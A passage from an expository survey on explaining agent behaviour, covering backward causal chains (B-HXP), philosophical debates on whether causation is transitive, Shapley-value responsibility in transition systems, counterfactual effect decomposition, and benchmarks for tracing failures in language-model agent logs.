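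*ACTER* (2024) reports the most relevant study, in which explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures behind simulated highway car crashes. Participants saw the crashes along with explanations in which some of the car's earlier actions were changed. Earlier studies had mostly shown people one state at a time, but these participants had to connect several states and actions with the outcome. Readers of a backward chain must do the same. The chain names the state that links each pair of actions, which could make the connections easier to follow, but only if the predicate describing that state is short enough to understand.

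In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), participants watched 12 videos of robot failures and, after each one, had to name the action that prompted the failure and suggest a solution. Researchers could use this task to test B-HXP by giving one group the full chain, a second group the same actions without the predicates, and a third only the recording. If the first two groups did equally well, the search could still use the predicates internally, but there would be little reason to show them to people.

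## Is a cause of a cause also a cause of the outcome?

In the chain for Bob's day, B-HXP finds that shopping made "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge" more likely, and that eating made "Bob is not hungry" more likely. Anyone who reads the chain will conclude that Bob isn't hungry because he went shopping. B-HXP does not test that claim directly, and it follows only if influence passes along the links of the chain.

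A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Bob is taller than Carol and Carol is taller than Ann, Bob must be taller than Ann. "Friend of" isn't, because a friend of Ann's friend may never have met Ann. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether causation is transitive.

### Why Lewis defined causation by chains

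Lewis's *Causation* (1973) starts from the but-for test: one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each depends on the one before. Lewis counted an event as a cause of every later event in such a chain, even those that would have happened without it. He explained this briefly: "Causation must always be transitive; causal dependence may not be".

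Chains also gave Lewis a way to deal with preemption. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have fired instead. But it does depend on the trainee's bullet being in the air. If the bullet had vanished in flight, the supervisor would not have fired, because the trainee already had, and the victim would have lived. The bullet being in the air depends on the shot, so a chain of dependence leads from the shot to the death.

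### The hiker and the boulder

A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and would not have survived that boulder without ducking. Under Lewis's definition, the boulder's fall therefore caused the hiker to survive. Yet without the boulder, the hiker would not have been in danger. Hitchcock, who takes the example from an early draft of Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, treats it as a counterexample to transitivity.

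Hall has other cases with the same structure. In one, an alarm clock wakes an enemy pilot in time for a patrol. Billy shoots the pilot down, which leaves Suzy free to bomb her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, and the shot depends on the alarm. But if the alarm had not rung, the pilot would have stayed in bed. The alarm led to both the threat to Suzy's mission and the shot that removed it.

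Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. The but-for test detects dependence. In production, one event helps to bring about another, as when one billiard ball sets the next one moving. Hall holds that only production is transitive. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, but ducking only stopped the boulder from killing the hiker, so the boulder's fall doesn't have to count as a cause of the survival.

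This is a problem for B-HXP because its importance scores measure dependence, as differences in probability between actions. If Hall is right, a chain of high scores does not guarantee that the end of the chain depends on its beginning. A method that traced production would avoid this problem, but Hall's analysis of production is speculative and covers only worlds without chance. Hall is much more confident that production and dependence are distinct than in that analysis.

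Hitchcock gives up transitivity and handles the assassins differently. The trainee's shot affects the victim by two routes, one through the bullet and one through the supervisor's decision not to fire. A route is active if the outcome depends on the candidate cause when we hold everything on the other routes as it actually was. If the supervisor still doesn't fire, the victim lives when the trainee doesn't shoot. The route through the bullet is therefore active, and the shot is a cause without any need for a chain. Halpern and Pass (2025) point out in *Causality Without Causal Models* that the Halpern-Pearl definition can isolate a single route in the same way.

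For the boulder, Hitchcock uses three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- F, whether the boulder falls,
- D, whether the hiker ducks, which equals F, and
- S, whether the hiker survives, which is 1 if F = 0 or D = 1.

The fall affects survival directly, by endangering the hiker, and indirectly, by making the hiker duck. If D is held at 1, the hiker survives with or without the boulder, so the direct route is inactive. The route through the ducking leaves no other variable to hold fixed, and the hiker still survives with or without the boulder, so that route is inactive too.

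This result depends on which variables we include. Hitchcock considers adding one for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, by which time it's too late to duck. If we hold that variable at "yes" and remove the fall, a boulder appears in mid-air without warning and the hiker dies, so the fall becomes a cause of survival. Hitchcock leaves the variable out because a boulder appearing there without falling is too far-fetched. A philosopher can make that judgement for a single example, but an artificial agent's recorded state usually includes the positions of nearby objects at every step, so a program would need some rule for ignoring such far-fetched combinations.

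### When is a chain safe?

Transitivity fails in these examples but seems to hold in most everyday causal chains. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern looks for conditions under which a but-for cause of a but-for cause of an outcome is also a but-for cause of that outcome.

One set of conditions for transitivity uses default states, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. If a billiards player doesn't shoot, ball A stays still. If the player doesn't shoot and ball A stays still, ball B stays still too. When each event leaves its default only because the earlier ones did, and the outcome is not the default, the chain is transitive. The boulder example doesn't meet these conditions, because the hiker survives by default.

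Many variables have no obvious default, so Halpern gives a second set of conditions:

- the middle variable lies on every causal path from the first to the last, and
- every value of the middle variable can result from some value of the first.

Suppose a student's top grade gets her into Cornell, so she moves to Ithaca. The grade affects where she lives only through the university that accepts her, and for each university on her list, there is some grade that would get her in. Her grade therefore caused the move. The boulder example fails the condition about paths because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

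A case from Michael McDermott fails the condition about values. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left hand and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The middle variable has three values: no press, a right-handed press and a left-handed press. The bite changes which hand the terrorist uses, but he presses the detonator whether or not the dog bites him, and only the value "no press" would have prevented the explosion.

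Bob's chain meets the conditions, assuming that shopping affects his hunger only through the fridge. The fridge is either full or not, and the condition about values always holds when the middle variable has only two values.

Halpern also proves a necessary and sufficient condition. Some change to the first variable must give the middle one a new value, and the two changes together must alter the outcome. Because changing the first variable already gives the middle one its new value, checking this condition amounts to running the but-for test on the first variable. In general, then, we can't be sure of a chain without testing whether changing its first variable changes the final outcome.

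### A boulder with numbers

B-HXP can make the same mistake. Suppose the state records whether a rolling boulder is absent, small or large. With no boulder, the hiker survives with probability 1. With a small one, the policy is to duck, and the hiker then survives with probability 0.9. Standing still is fatal. A large boulder is always fatal. In the recorded trajectory, the hiker takes two actions, kicking a small boulder loose and then ducking. The boulder would have stayed put if the hiker had walked on. The outcome is "the hiker is alive".

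With a window of one action, B-HXP covers one step, the action itself. Counting steps this way reproduces the 0.114 from the frozen lake. The formula printed in the paper covers one more step, and by then the boulder would have rolled past.

In the first round, ducking scores 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The state in which the hiker ducked has a utility of 0.9. Having no boulder is at least as good, with a utility of 1, and having a large one is worse, with a utility of 0. So two of the three values are good enough. With δ = 1 that isn't sufficient to drop the feature, and the new predicate is "the boulder is small". (The predicate also keeps the condition that the hiker is alive, which changes none of the scores.)

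Under the stopping rule in the paper's text, the search continues because the utility wasn't 0 and the kick has no score yet, although the printed loop would stop here. In the second round, kicking always produces a small boulder and walking on never does, so the kick scores 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score. The resulting explanation is that the hiker survived by kicking a boulder loose and then ducking.

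Scored directly against survival, with a horizon of two steps, the kick gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. It made survival less likely.

With δ = 0.6, two out of three is enough, so the boulder drops out of the predicate, leaving only "the hiker is alive". That is true one step later whether the hiker kicks or walks on, so the kick scores 0. B-HXP would still include the kick in the explanation, because it keeps the highest-scoring action in each window, however low the score, and the kick is the only action in this window.

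| How the kick is scored | Predicate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B-HXP, δ = 1 | The boulder is small | +1 |
| B-HXP, δ = 0.6 | The hiker is alive, one step later | 0 |
| Directly | The hiker is alive, two steps later | −0.1 |

No value of δ gives the right answer, because the score is 0 up to δ = 2/3 and 1 above it. The score also depends on how finely the state divides boulders by size. If the state distinguished large boulders from huge ones, which are just as deadly, only two of four values would be good enough, and the kick would score 1 even with δ = 0.6.

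The two links make different comparisons. Because of the kick, there was a small boulder instead of none. A small boulder was better for the hiker than a large one, but no action in this story could have led to a large one.

Philosophers who define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects face the same problem, and *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity* (1983) proves a sufficient condition for such chains to be transitive. A simple case is easy to work out. If an action affects the outcome only by making some predicate d true or false, then

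effect on the outcome = (change in the chance of d) × (chance of the outcome if d is true − chance if d is false)

For the kick, this is 1 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.1, the same as the direct score. B-HXP calculates the first factor and leaves out the second. It does establish that some states outside the new predicate are worse, since otherwise it would have dropped more features. But it doesn't check whether the agent's other actions would have led to those states or to better ones.

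With a window of two actions, B-HXP would have avoided the mistake, because it would have scored both actions directly against survival, chosen the ducking and stopped. The error can occur only when there is a boundary between windows, and a long trajectory has many such boundaries.

### Does repairing a machine cause it to fail?

Exact rules don't remove the problem. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a power plant's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The effect to explain is "the cooling system has failed". The system can fail only when it is working and can be repaired only when it has failed.

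The achievement causal chain contains the first failure, the repair, and the second failure. The second failure put the system in the failed state, where it remained. It was possible only because the repair had restored the system, and the repair was possible only because the first failure had broken it. So the repair counts as a cause of the final failed state, and so does the first failure, because it made the repair possible.

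There is a reasonable case for this verdict. The second failure could not have happened without the repair, and Lewis wanted "a broad and nondiscriminatory concept of causation", in which background conditions count as much as the events people usually blame. Hall defends a similar verdict in an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it on fire. The forest was there to burn in June partly because of the rain, so the rain counts as a cause of the fire. Hall argues that sounding absurd isn't enough to refute this verdict, but accepts it only in the sense that the fire depended on the rain, because the rain did not produce the fire.

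The argument against counting the repair as a cause is that it made no difference to the outcome. The June fire would not have happened without the rain, but the cooling system would have been out of order at the end even without the repair, because it would have stayed broken. Liu and Belle's way of removing actions confirms this. If the repair is removed, the second failure becomes impossible and drops out too, but the first failure is enough to leave the system out of order. If the first failure is removed, the repair drops out too, but the second failure still occurs. Only the second failure passes the but-for test by itself. Liu and Belle's full definition still includes the repair, because their cause is always an opening part of the history, and here it has to run up to the second failure.

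The repair resembles a switch that sends current through one of two circuits when either will light the same lamp. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue that such a switch is not a cause of the light, and they propose a definition that excludes it. Under their definition, one may hold other variables fixed only if changing the candidate cause would not affect them. Changing the switch affects both circuits, so neither can be held fixed, and the lamp is on either way. For the same reason, the repair does not count as a cause if one variable represents being out of order since the first failure and another represents being out of order since the second.

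Much of the disagreement disappears once the outcome is stated precisely. If the outcome is "the cooling system has failed twice", the repair passes the but-for test, because the system could not have failed again without it. An engineer who asks why the system broke down again has good reason to look at the repair. But the chain is misleading if the engineer asks why the plant has no cooling, since leaving the system broken would not have helped.

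The same procedure handles the boulder example correctly. The hiker was alive throughout, so no action achieved survival and the chain is empty. The kick would enter a chain only for an effect that began during the story, such as "a boulder has missed the hiker".

### Dilution and what to do about it

Saulières and colleagues warn users that in long chains "the notion of causality can quickly become highly diluted". The first new predicate is a possible cause of the outcome, but the second is only a possible cause of that possible cause. They attribute this dilution to studying a single cause at each step, which they do to save computation.

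Dilution occurs even when every link is sound. Suppose each of three links raises the probability of the next thing by 0.5, and each predicate carries all the influence of the one before. By the formula above, the first action raises the probability of the outcome by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The chain that starts with the kick fails for a different reason. The kick's link to the small boulder has full strength, but a small boulder makes survival less likely than no boulder does.

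We can't tell from the published scores how much dilution there is. In the Connect Four win, the four chosen moves score 0.726, 0.113, 0.003 and 0.003, from last to first. In the drone example, the scores are 0.114, 0.008, 0.09 and 0.034. Each score refers to a different predicate, and without the missing second factor we can't multiply them to get an effect on the outcome. So the action that scored 0.09 didn't necessarily matter more for the drone's final position than the one that scored 0.008.

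The simplest remedy is to stop early, for instance once the best score in a window falls below 0.05. That would leave two moves in the Connect Four explanation and remove the two that scored almost zero. In the drone example, the search would stop after one action and never reach the 0.09. A cut-off also wouldn't exclude the kick, which has a perfect score. A limit on the number of rounds would exclude it, but would also exclude everything that happened earlier, including Bob's shopping.

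Keeping several causes at each step addresses the reason that Saulières and colleagues give. It would help when an outcome needs two things at once, like the forest fire that needs both a match and lightning. A search that keeps one action per round can follow the events that led to the match and miss those that led to the lightning. But keeping several causes makes the search branch. With two causes per round, five rounds produce up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 entries, although many would repeat the same actions. More branches also don't make any single link more reliable, and in the boulder example there is no second action to add.

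The remedy that does catch the kick is to score each chosen action again against the original outcome at the real end of the trajectory. This brings back the long horizon that B-HXP was designed to avoid, but only for the few actions in the chain. Simulation can replace the exact calculation. The hiker would survive about 90 of 100 simulated runs after the kick, give or take 3, and all 100 after walking on. Smaller effects need many more runs. If the outcome has a probability near 0.5, distinguishing a difference of 0.003 from chance would take more than 200,000 runs per action.

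A direct score alone should not be used to decide which actions stay in the chain, because that brings back the problem Lewis wanted chains to solve. The trainee's shot scores 0 against the victim's death, since the supervisor would have fired if the trainee hadn't. The repair also scores 0 against the final state of the cooling system. Most people would call the shot a cause, but many would not call the repair one. A negative score is a good reason to remove an action from an explanation of a success, but a score of 0 can mean either that the action was irrelevant or that a backup would have had the same effect.

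Lee and Bareinboim try to separate these cases by requiring each intermediate step to be a cause of the final outcome, not just of the next step. Their definition also requires that the alternative to the candidate cause not meet the same conditions. The boulder's fall doesn't count as a cause of the hiker's survival, because the ducking changes with the fall and the hiker survives either way. However, they acknowledge that preemption and switching look alike in a model with too few intermediate variables. In Hitchcock's model of the assassins, the supervisor's decision changes with the trainee's, just as the second circuit changes with the switch, so their definition would reject the trainee's shot too. They tested their algorithm on random models with up to 20 variables.

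## Can responsibility be shared out over the whole trajectory at once?

Scoring every action against the original outcome would have left the kick that loosened the boulder out of the explanation. HXP scores actions this way, but it changes only one action at a time, and some outcomes would have changed only if two actions had been different. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a system can misbehave, therefore test sets of choices and then divide the responsibility among the choices in each set.

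### Three switches and a crash

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues) explains its method with a railway accident. The first switch sends a train to either the second or the third switch. Each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished track. In the accident, the train passed the first and second switches and crashed on the unfinished track.

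The railway is a transition system, a list of states and possible moves between them, without probabilities. To test a set of states, one leaves the choices in those states open. In every other state the train visited, one removes all moves except the one it made. One then checks whether different choices in the set's states could have prevented the crash.

The answer can depend on states the train never visited, such as the third switch. The optimistic version assumes that these states are set to avoid the crash, so either the first or the second switch could have prevented it alone. The pessimistic version assumes that they are set to cause it. The second switch could still have prevented the crash alone, but the first could have done so only if the third were also set to avoid it.

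Baier and colleagues divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine opening up the states' choices one at a time in a random order. A state's share is the probability that the crash first becomes preventable when its turn comes. With n states, and v(C) equal to 1 if the set C could have prevented the crash and 0 otherwise, the share is

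share(s) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C with s added) − v(C)], summed over all sets C without s

Exactly one state makes the difference in each order, so the shares add up to 1 if the crash was preventable at all.

In the optimistic version, the first and second switches get 1/2 each. In the pessimistic version, the three switches have six possible orders. The second switch makes the difference in the four where it comes first or in the middle. When it comes last, the other two have already made the crash preventable, so the later of those two gets the credit. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the second switch and 1/6 for each of the others.

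Now suppose the second switch is jammed and always leads to the unfinished track. Only the first and third switches together could then have prevented the crash, and they get 1/2 each. Two switches that could each have prevented the crash alone also get 1/2 each, so the shares don't show whether one choice was enough or both were needed.

An older measure does distinguish them. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes how Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern base an event's responsibility on the smallest change that makes it decisive. In the railway, a switch that is decisive only if m others also change has responsibility 1/(m + 1).

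| What would have prevented the crash | Shapley shares | Smallest-change measure |
|---|---|---|
| The first or the second switch alone | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Only the first and third together | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The second alone, or the first and third together | 2/3 for the second, 1/6 for each of the others | 1 for the second, 1/2 for each of the others |

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) object in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that the smallest-change measure does not account for how many sets a state could complete. A state that is decisive in one small set outranks a state that is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger ones. Reporting the smallest preventing sets alongside the Shapley shares would reflect both the size and the number of sets in which a state is decisive.

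### What happens off the recorded path?

The optimistic version suits questions about whether success was still possible. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues apply it to a lost game of peg solitaire, in which the player jumps pegs over one another and tries to leave only one. The last position with a positive share comes just before the eighth of the 12 moves. The player could still have won from there, but the eighth move made winning impossible.

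The shares alone would not have identified the eighth move. Baier and colleagues prove that in the optimistic version, when the outcome is reaching a bad state, every responsible state gets the same share. Any earlier position where a different move would also have led to a win gets the same share as the position where the player lost the game, even if the move made in the earlier position was harmless.

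Bob's day has the same problem. Here the outcome to prevent is "Bob is not hungry", and any different choice is assumed to take him to a state outside the recording. In the optimistic version, every choice after that helps to keep him hungry, so a change in any of the first five states is enough. Work, shopping, watching TV, the nap and the meal each get 1/5 of the responsibility. In the pessimistic version, he eats at the next opportunity, so skipping the recorded meal may not be enough. Unlike HXP, neither version uses a policy to determine what Bob would really have done next.

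The 2025 paper extends the method to other kinds of outcome. For a failure to reach a goal, the optimistic shares are again all equal. But if the system must keep returning to some state, as a robot must return to its charger, two choices may both be necessary even in the optimistic version, because the system has to leave the recorded path at two points to complete a new loop.

### A million states, few of them responsible

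The optimistic version is quick to compute for bad states and missed goals, because each state can be tested by itself. The pessimistic version is #P-hard, as is deriving an exact predicate in B-HXP. Thirty states have more than a billion subsets, which is roughly the limit for checking every subset, according to Baier, Klatt and colleagues.

The refinement algorithm starts with all the states in one block and splits only blocks that can change the outcome. It took 1.7 seconds on a model with 999,002 states, one of which was responsible. It can't help when most states matter. In a model where all 22 candidates were responsible, it increased the running time from 0.73 to 0.91 seconds.

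They also used the algorithm to find a bug in a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges and about 1.7 million states. They grouped the states into 53 parts of the program, and in under 30 seconds the tool assigned half of the responsibility to Centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler. The code for Centrifuge 5 contained a wrong comparison sign, which could make the centrifuge stop too early. The scheduler wasn't faulty, but it received an equal share because it could have kept samples away from that centrifuge.

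How the switches are grouped can change their shares of responsibility. In a larger version of the railway, five switches replace the third one, and any of them could have saved the train. The first switch's share rises from 1/6 to 0.357, because it can now work with any of the five, and the second's falls from 2/3 to 0.524. Treating the five switches as one group restores the original shares. A share therefore has meaning only for a particular way of dividing up the system.

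### Replaying the episode with the same luck

None of these models contains chance. On slippery ice, one also has to decide what to do with the slips that happened. A structural causal model separates them from the agent's choices with two kinds of equation:

next state = f(state, action, noise)

action = g(state, noise)

All the randomness is in the noise terms, which are independent of one another. Rerunning the episode with the same noise but a different action requires finding noise values that fit the recorded trajectory. Usually many do, so a program samples some of them, reruns the episode with each, and averages the outcomes. The difference between this average and the recorded outcome is the total counterfactual effect of changing the action.

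As the example of the agent that chose down, slid left and fell into a hole showed, the transition probabilities don't settle what would have happened if it had chosen up. Researchers get a single answer by adding an assumption about how the noise works. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-Max model. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs:

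next state = the s with the largest log P(s | state, action) + noise(s)

This model has counterfactual stability, which means the result can switch from the recorded state to another only if the new action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the recorded state's. On the ice, the chances of sliding left and right are the same for up as for down, so a slide to the left cannot become a slide to the right. The result can change only to the cell above, with probability 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so the agent would still have fallen into the hole with probability 0.625.

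*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) assumes noise monotonicity instead. Under this assumption, we put the possible next states in a fixed order, and a higher noise value must never lead to an earlier state in that order. The counterfactual outcome can depend heavily on which order we choose. If we number the cells of the lake column by column from the left, the cell to the left comes first for both up and down, so the low noise value that caused the slide would cause it again. If we number them row by row from the top, the cell above comes first, and the same noise value would have carried the agent up to safety.

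| Assumption about the noise | Chance of the same fall after choosing up |
|---|---|
| Monotonic, cells numbered by column | 1 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.625 |
| Monotonic, cells numbered by row | 0 |

All three models reproduce the transition probabilities exactly, so we could not identify the correct one from any amount of data from the lake. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the assumptions are in doubt, but here the range would be 0 to 1, which is uninformative. For choosing right, the assumption makes no difference.

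### Dividing one action's effect

Triantafyllou and colleagues study how a single action affects the outcome when several agents act after it. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician accepts or overrides them. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

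The override would have changed the patient's condition and also what the clinician and the AI did later. To separate these influences, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the episode:

- In the recorded version, the chance of success is 0, because the treatment failed.
- If the treatment at step 10 stays as it was, but both agents later act as they would have done after the override, the chance is about 0.374.
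- If the override has all its effects, the chance is 0.82.

Their formula is

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse effect through the states

The effect through the agents is 0.374 − 0 = 0.374. The reverse effect is the change from undoing the override's influence on the patient while keeping the agents' new actions, which is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. Subtracting the reverse effect from the effect through the agents gives the total effect, 0.374 + 0.446 = 0.82. About 46% of it therefore comes from the agents' responses and 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

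The formula always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same middle number. But a different middle version, in which the treatment changes and the agents repeat their recorded actions, can give a different split, because a later action may help only if the patient's condition has changed too. In the paper's other environment, the effect through the agents and the effect through the states, both measured from the recorded episode, don't add up to the total.

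Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part with the Shapley value. They suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame for the action, which leaves 26.5% for those responses. They divide the states' part according to how much knowing each state's noise reduces the uncertainty about the effect. In the example, knowing what the patient's state would have been at step 13 removes almost all of that uncertainty.

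They also generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions, about 15 per failure, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Some of these are alternatives at the same step, but a test of single actions still leaves many candidates for the cause. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always add up to the joint effect. The clinician's average share fell to zero as the clinician came to accept every recommendation. This is sensible, but the researchers had no correct shares to compare theirs with.

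The other environment, in which a language model directs two agents that collect objects in a grid, shows a weakness. The researchers force one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responds by sending it to a different destination. The method assigns all of the agents' part to the agent carrying the object and none to the language model. This happens because the method sets each agent's later actions directly, and the carrier's new actions already include following the new instruction. An agent that can influence the world only by instructing others will always get a share of zero, even if its instructions were the problem.

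### Responsibility that belongs to nobody

A third way to treat chance is to average over it, as HXP does. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines this averaging with the Shapley value. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash if neither stops. The first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 even if it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, so the crash is certain.

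If the first car alone had braked, the probability of a crash would have fallen from 1 to 0.2. If the second car had been braking anyway, the first car's braking would have lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.12. The average reduction, 0.64, is the first car's responsibility. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its braking would have reduced the probability of a crash more. The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, because it is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

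Mu and Najib's formula needs no assumption about hidden noise, but it measures the responsibility of strategies, not of actions in one recorded episode. Suppose the second car braked and skidded, the first didn't brake, and they crashed. The formula gives the first car a responsibility of 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. If we hold the second car's skid fixed and assume that the skids are independent, the first car would have avoided the crash with probability 0.8 by braking. The formula's number is lower because it includes the possibility that the second car stops, although we know it didn't.

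### A chain or a list of shares

| | B-HXP | Backward responsibility | Effect decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of chance | Averages over it | Has none | Holds it as it was |
| Joint causes | Keeps one action per round | Tests sets of states | Changes one action and divides its effect |
| Main cost | Deriving predicates | Number of sets | Rerunning every agent, for many sets of agents |
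| Result | Actions linked by predicates | A share for each state | Shares for later agents and states |

Scoring everything against the original outcome avoids the question of whether causation is transitive and treats joint causes more evenly. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first. An achievement causal chain would contain only Suzy's throw. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, hold both equally responsible, because the bottle would have survived only if both had acted differently. They compare the case with two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing of each other. Few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. However, dividing responsibility equally doesn't show that it was Suzy's stone that broke the bottle.

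All of these methods take a lot of computation for long episodes. Random sampling can replace the exact Shapley calculation, but when Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues ran it for a minute on a model with 1,280 states, the typical error was still about 0.01, while the average share was below 0.001. Sampling at that precision can find a few large shares but cannot rank the small ones. Effect decomposition has to rerun the agents for every sampled episode, and in the grid environment the language model took more than 90% of that time.

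A list of shares also leaves out how the steps fit together. If a method gave shopping and eating 1/2 each in Bob's day, the list would leave out the full fridge that connects them. The program by Tsirtsis and colleagues keeps these connections by returning a whole alternative episode, the best one that differs from the recording in at most k actions. It works backward from the last step. At each state it either keeps the recorded action or switches to the best alternative, which uses up one of the k changes, depending on which gives the better expected result. With k = 2, it can find two changes that help only in combination. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the number of actions and k, and with the square of the number of states, so it suits problems with few states. The alternative episode shows how things could have gone better, but the reader has to compare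 it with the recording to see what went wrong.

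## How are the failures of language-model agents traced back to a step?

HXP, B-HXP and the methods that divide responsibility all need a model of the environment, but people who debug a language-model agent usually have only its log, which lists messages, tool calls and tool results such as web pages or program output. Several agents may have contributed to the log.

Nobody can compute an importance score from such a log, because no table gives the probability that a website is down or that one agent misunderstands another's request. An action can be any text, so nobody can average over the other available actions either. B-HXP also can't derive new predicates, because a conversation has no fixed list of features.

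However, text can be false, while a risky move on the frozen lake, such as going left beside a hole, cannot. If a data sheet gives a hall's area as 180 square metres and an agent reports 130, anyone who reads both can see the mistake. Methods for language-model agents therefore look for the step that went wrong, whereas HXP looks for the action that made the outcome more likely.

The main difficulty is that later steps repeat earlier mistakes and often make them more obvious. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls this "downstream contamination". In an example from *AgentTrace*, agents are writing a report on research papers about attention, the mechanism at the core of most language models. At step 3, one agent wrongly notes that other methods are replacing attention. At step 4, a second agent writes that the field is moving away from it, and at step 5, a third concludes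 that models of this type are becoming obsolete. GPT-4 incorrectly identified step 4 as the source of the error. In 82 of its 173 wrong answers on that paper's benchmark, it named the step where the error surfaced.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the definition that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and let the later steps change in response. Call the new trajectory τₜ. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction leads to success:

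t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

This is a but-for test that also requires the original action to be a mistake and its replacement to be correct. Without these conditions, an agent that retrieved a good table could be blamed for another agent's misreading of it, because the other agent might have read a different table correctly.

The result also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this assumes that everything after the correction goes right, so the first mistake is decisive in any task the agents could still have solved, even if an agent noticed and fixed that mistake two steps later.

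Several later papers instead let the run continue from the corrected state. Then a run with two independent mistakes may have no decisive step, because correcting one leaves the other in place. *FALAT* covers such runs by defining a decisive step set, the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to prevent the failure. In practice it focuses on single steps, because the benchmark labels only one step per trajectory.

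A log doesn't show how the run would have continued if a step had been corrected. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate. Its method, like most of those below, therefore has a language model read the log and estimate, without replaying the run, whether the correction would have made it succeed.

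### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the usual benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed trajectories in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required web searches, documents or calculations. An algorithm assembled a separate team for each of 126 questions, and these algorithm-generated trajectories have at most ten steps. The other 58 trajectories come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

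Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each trajectory, so the scores below measure agreement with their judgement. Zhang and colleagues then tested three simple ways to use a language model:

- *All-at-once*: the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- *Step-by-step*: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
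- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

The table shows how often GPT-4o found the exact step, depending on whether it also received the right answer to the question.

| Method | Generated, with answer | Generated, without | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
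| All-at-once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

When they weren't given the right answer, all three did worse on the generated trajectories than choosing a step at random. On the longest hand-crafted trajectories, with 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy was close to zero.

All-at-once was much better at naming the responsible agent, with 51% to 55% correct. But *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that this is a coarser measure, because the same agent may act many times, so a wrong step can still belong to the right agent. In Magentic-One, the agent that browses the web made more decisive errors than any other, so always blaming it would also score fairly well.

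Newer models still rarely find the exact step. *DeFA* reports all-at-once scores between 14.7% and 17.9% for three of them on all 184 trajectories, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. One of the three, GLM-5.2, chose the exact step in 17.9% of trajectories and was at most one step away in 46.7%, so it missed by exactly one step in more than a quarter of them. Miscounting could explain some of these misses, since a model that identifies the right message in a long log still has to give its number.

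### Following a wrong answer back to its sources

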